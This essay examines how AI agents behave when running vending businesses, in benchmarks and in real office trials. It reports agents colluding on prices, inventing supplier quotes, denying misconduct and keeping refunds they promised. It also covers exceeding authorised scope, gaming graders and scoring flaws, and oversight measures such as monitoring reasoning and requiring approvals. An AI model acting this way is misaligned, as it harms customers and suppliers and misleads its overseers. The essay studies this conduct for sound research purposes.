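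*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of vending operations, argues that an agent's final result reveals little about why it succeeded or failed. Andon Labs also reads the agents' emails and private reasoning, which show how the agents made some of their money.

### Fake quotes, unpaid refunds and cartels

In the Arena version of Vending-Bench 2, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, agents in the July 2026 round could email one another, trade and transfer money. They knew that their rivals were AI agents but not which models. Each agent's score is its own balance.

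Suppose two such machines sell water that costs them $1 a bottle, and ten people a day buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $3, each sells five bottles and makes $10. If one drops its price to $2.50, it sells all ten and makes $15, while the other makes nothing. If both drop to $2.50, each makes $7.50. For the sellers this is a prisoner's dilemma, and a price cartel is the cooperative solution. Readiness to cooperate, which helps everyone in a public goods game, here helps the sellers at the customers' expense.

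Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel of this kind, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism also reports that the model deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied doing so months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to a rival that desperately needed stock. Inc. reports that the model promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided to keep the money.

Later models differ a good deal in what they are willing to do:

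| Model | Price fixing | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less often | None reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | In 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | In all six Arena games | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Considered and rejected about thirty times | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | None reported | Never |
| GPT-6 Sol | No | Yes |
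| Grok 4.7 | No | Yes |

The entry for Fable 5 comes from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. That report also describes a plan to make a competitor depend on Fable 5 for stock so that Fable 5 could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the newest models. Models often misremember prices, so the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up.

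Some of the lies were carefully constructed. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. It also claimed to have done business with that distributor for months, when it had been three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked for a price of $1.00 but been refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to keep quiet about duplicate shipments.

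The objective alone can't explain this conduct. GPT-6 Astra had the same kind of target, yet it never lied to a supplier and earned more than every Claude, Grok and other GPT model in the table. The objective therefore didn't require lying, even for a high balance, but its wording probably left the choice to the model. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic, which makes Claude, seems to have changed the model's choice about collusion but not about lying to suppliers, so an agent may respect one unwritten limit and still ignore another.

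Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5, but both balances come from solo runs, where there was nobody to form a cartel with, so refusing to form cartels can't explain the difference. For the same reason, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* is wrong to attribute Opus 5's record of $11,182 partly to broken agreements with rivals. The Arena scores are lower. In September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 over four games, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Each model earned between 12% and 27% less than its solo result, presumably because rivals took some of its customers and forced prices down.

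TechRepublic points out that all of this happened in a simulation, and an agent that suspects its suppliers are fake may lie to them more readily than to real ones. General honesty tests don't establish how an agent will behave in business either. Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models, but it colluded in every Arena game.

### High prices without an agreement

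The Arena agents negotiated their cartels by email, but agents can also keep prices high without talking to each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over many rounds. Each agent's task was to maximise its own long-run profit, and it could see past prices, its own results and its own notes. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

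Prices soon settled above the competitive level, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. In the water example, a seller can stay at $3 because it expects that a price cut would start a price war and leave both sellers worse off. The researchers found signs of this reasoning in the agents' written plans. Small changes in the prompt also had a large effect. Prices rose further when the prompt included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and less when it included a note that pricing below the competitor usually sells more of the product. A shop owner could easily write either of these harmless-looking phrases.

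GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may well behave differently, but the problem found in the experiment doesn't depend on the model. Competition law mainly targets agreements between companies, and these agents had made none. An owner who read all of an agent's emails would catch Opus 5's cartels but would find nothing wrong in the emails of a pricing agent that never cuts its prices.

### Customers who ask for discounts

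In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius run a real vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius sold custom merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes, lost money at first and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The staff talked it into steep discounts.

According to Anthropic's account of the experiment (2025), Claudius also missed easy profits. Someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, and it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were entitled to its staff discount, it announced an end to the discount but was offering discounts again within days.

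In the original Vending-Bench, a formula simulates the customers. They respond to prices but, unlike real customers, can't complain that a price is unfair, ask for a favour or invent a reason why they deserve a free cube. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents made all the business decisions. The agents took requests through Slack, so every customer could add text to an agent's prompt. Although trained to be helpful, a model in this role has to refuse people who ask it for help, and Claudius often failed to refuse them.

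A similar experiment at the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 went no better. One agent ran a newsroom kiosk, and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

These customers probably pushed harder than ordinary shoppers would, because Anthropic's staff knew how such models work and the journalists were deliberately trying to break the system. Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent, Luna, $100,000, a company credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. The $7,500 monthly rent alone would use up the money in a little over thirteen months if the shop sold nothing. The founders told Observer that they want to find out what the agent can't handle rather than make retail profits.

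Claudius gave away its owner's money when dealing with colleagues. A year later, Opus 4.6 kept a customer's money in a simulation where it dealt with strangers. The difference could come from the change in models or from who they were dealing with, and no published experiment seems to separate the two explanations. An experiment could do so by giving a current model the same prompt in a real business and a simulated one. The real customers should not know what the model is being tested for.

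An owner needs to know whether an agent is pursuing its objective too weakly or too ruthlessly before making the objective more forceful, because the two failures need opposite remedies. An instruction such as "do whatever it takes" might have stopped the discounts, but it could also encourage an agent to invent quotes.

### What the objective leaves out

Agents also pursue goals excessively outside shops. In evaluations, they have sometimes cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that that model's successor is very good at pleasing an AI grader but often misjudges what the user wanted.

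*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares this problem with one that economists know from employment contracts, which can't say what an employee should do in every situation because nobody can foresee them all and writing them down would cost too much. Contracts between people still work because laws, customs and common sense fill the gaps. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way even though the contract doesn't mention vases, but a machine rewarded only for moving boxes gets no reward for avoiding it.

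The vending prompt is a contract of this kind. It covers the $2 fee and the delivery address, but its sentences about the goal don't cover what to do when a supplier ships an order twice, or what the agent may claim about another supplier's prices. Unlike the machine with the boxes, today's language models know the relevant customs. Opus 5.5 recognised collusion as wrong and rejected it, and its inventive letters to suppliers required a good understanding of honest business. What an agent does where the contract is silent therefore depends less on whether it knows the customs than on which ones it treats as binding when following them costs money.

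An owner can try to close the gap with fuller instructions, which help most when the agent lacks a good method, as Devstral-Small did in Diplomacy. But the owner then has to do some of the agent's thinking in advance, and advice that suits most situations can be harmful in others, as it was for the starving NetHack agent. Agents may also stop following instructions, as the Civilization agent did. The pricing experiments suggest that an added phrase can also change behaviour in ways its author didn't intend.

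Stating limits restricts the agent less. An agent told "Tell no supplier anything false about prices" can still choose products, suppliers and prices. Models can respect a limit they are given, as the agents in the fishing simulation did, but there is little direct evidence from business. An obvious experiment would be to run Vending-Bench 2 with and without a sentence forbidding lies and price agreements, but nobody seems to have published the results of one. GPT-6 Astra's balance suggests that such a sentence need not reduce profit much.

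A written limit still works only if the agent obeys it, and GPT-6.1 Astra's tests cast doubt on that. The harness can enforce some limits directly. If it had blocked any purchase above $200, the agent running the newsroom kiosk could not have bought a PlayStation, however persuasive the journalists were. Honesty is much harder to enforce this way, because software can check the amount of a purchase more easily than the truth of a claim.

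Frequent feedback leaves the agent free to act and corrects it afterwards, but the result depends on what the feedback covers. Vending agents already receive daily sales reports, which help them set prices. But if a lie gets the agent cheaper soda, feedback about money alone rewards the lie, so someone would also have to check the agent's conduct. A year in Vending-Bench 2 averages 8 to 16 messages a day, which the owner could skim. The agent's total output of 60 to 100 million tokens averages more than 160,000 tokens a day, the length of a long novel. The owner would therefore need software to search the agent's reasoning, which is where Opus 5.5 worked out its false prices.

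Required approvals reduce autonomy the most, since the agent has to stop and wait. An owner can limit this loss by requiring approval only for rare and serious steps, such as making an agreement with a competitor or refusing a refund. The approver also has to be stricter than the agent. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, another Claude model, which approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic had more success with a fixed procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before it promised anything. A human approver would be harder to persuade but sees only what the agent submits, so an order for soda at $1.00 a can looks like a good deal if the approver doesn't know how the agent got the price.
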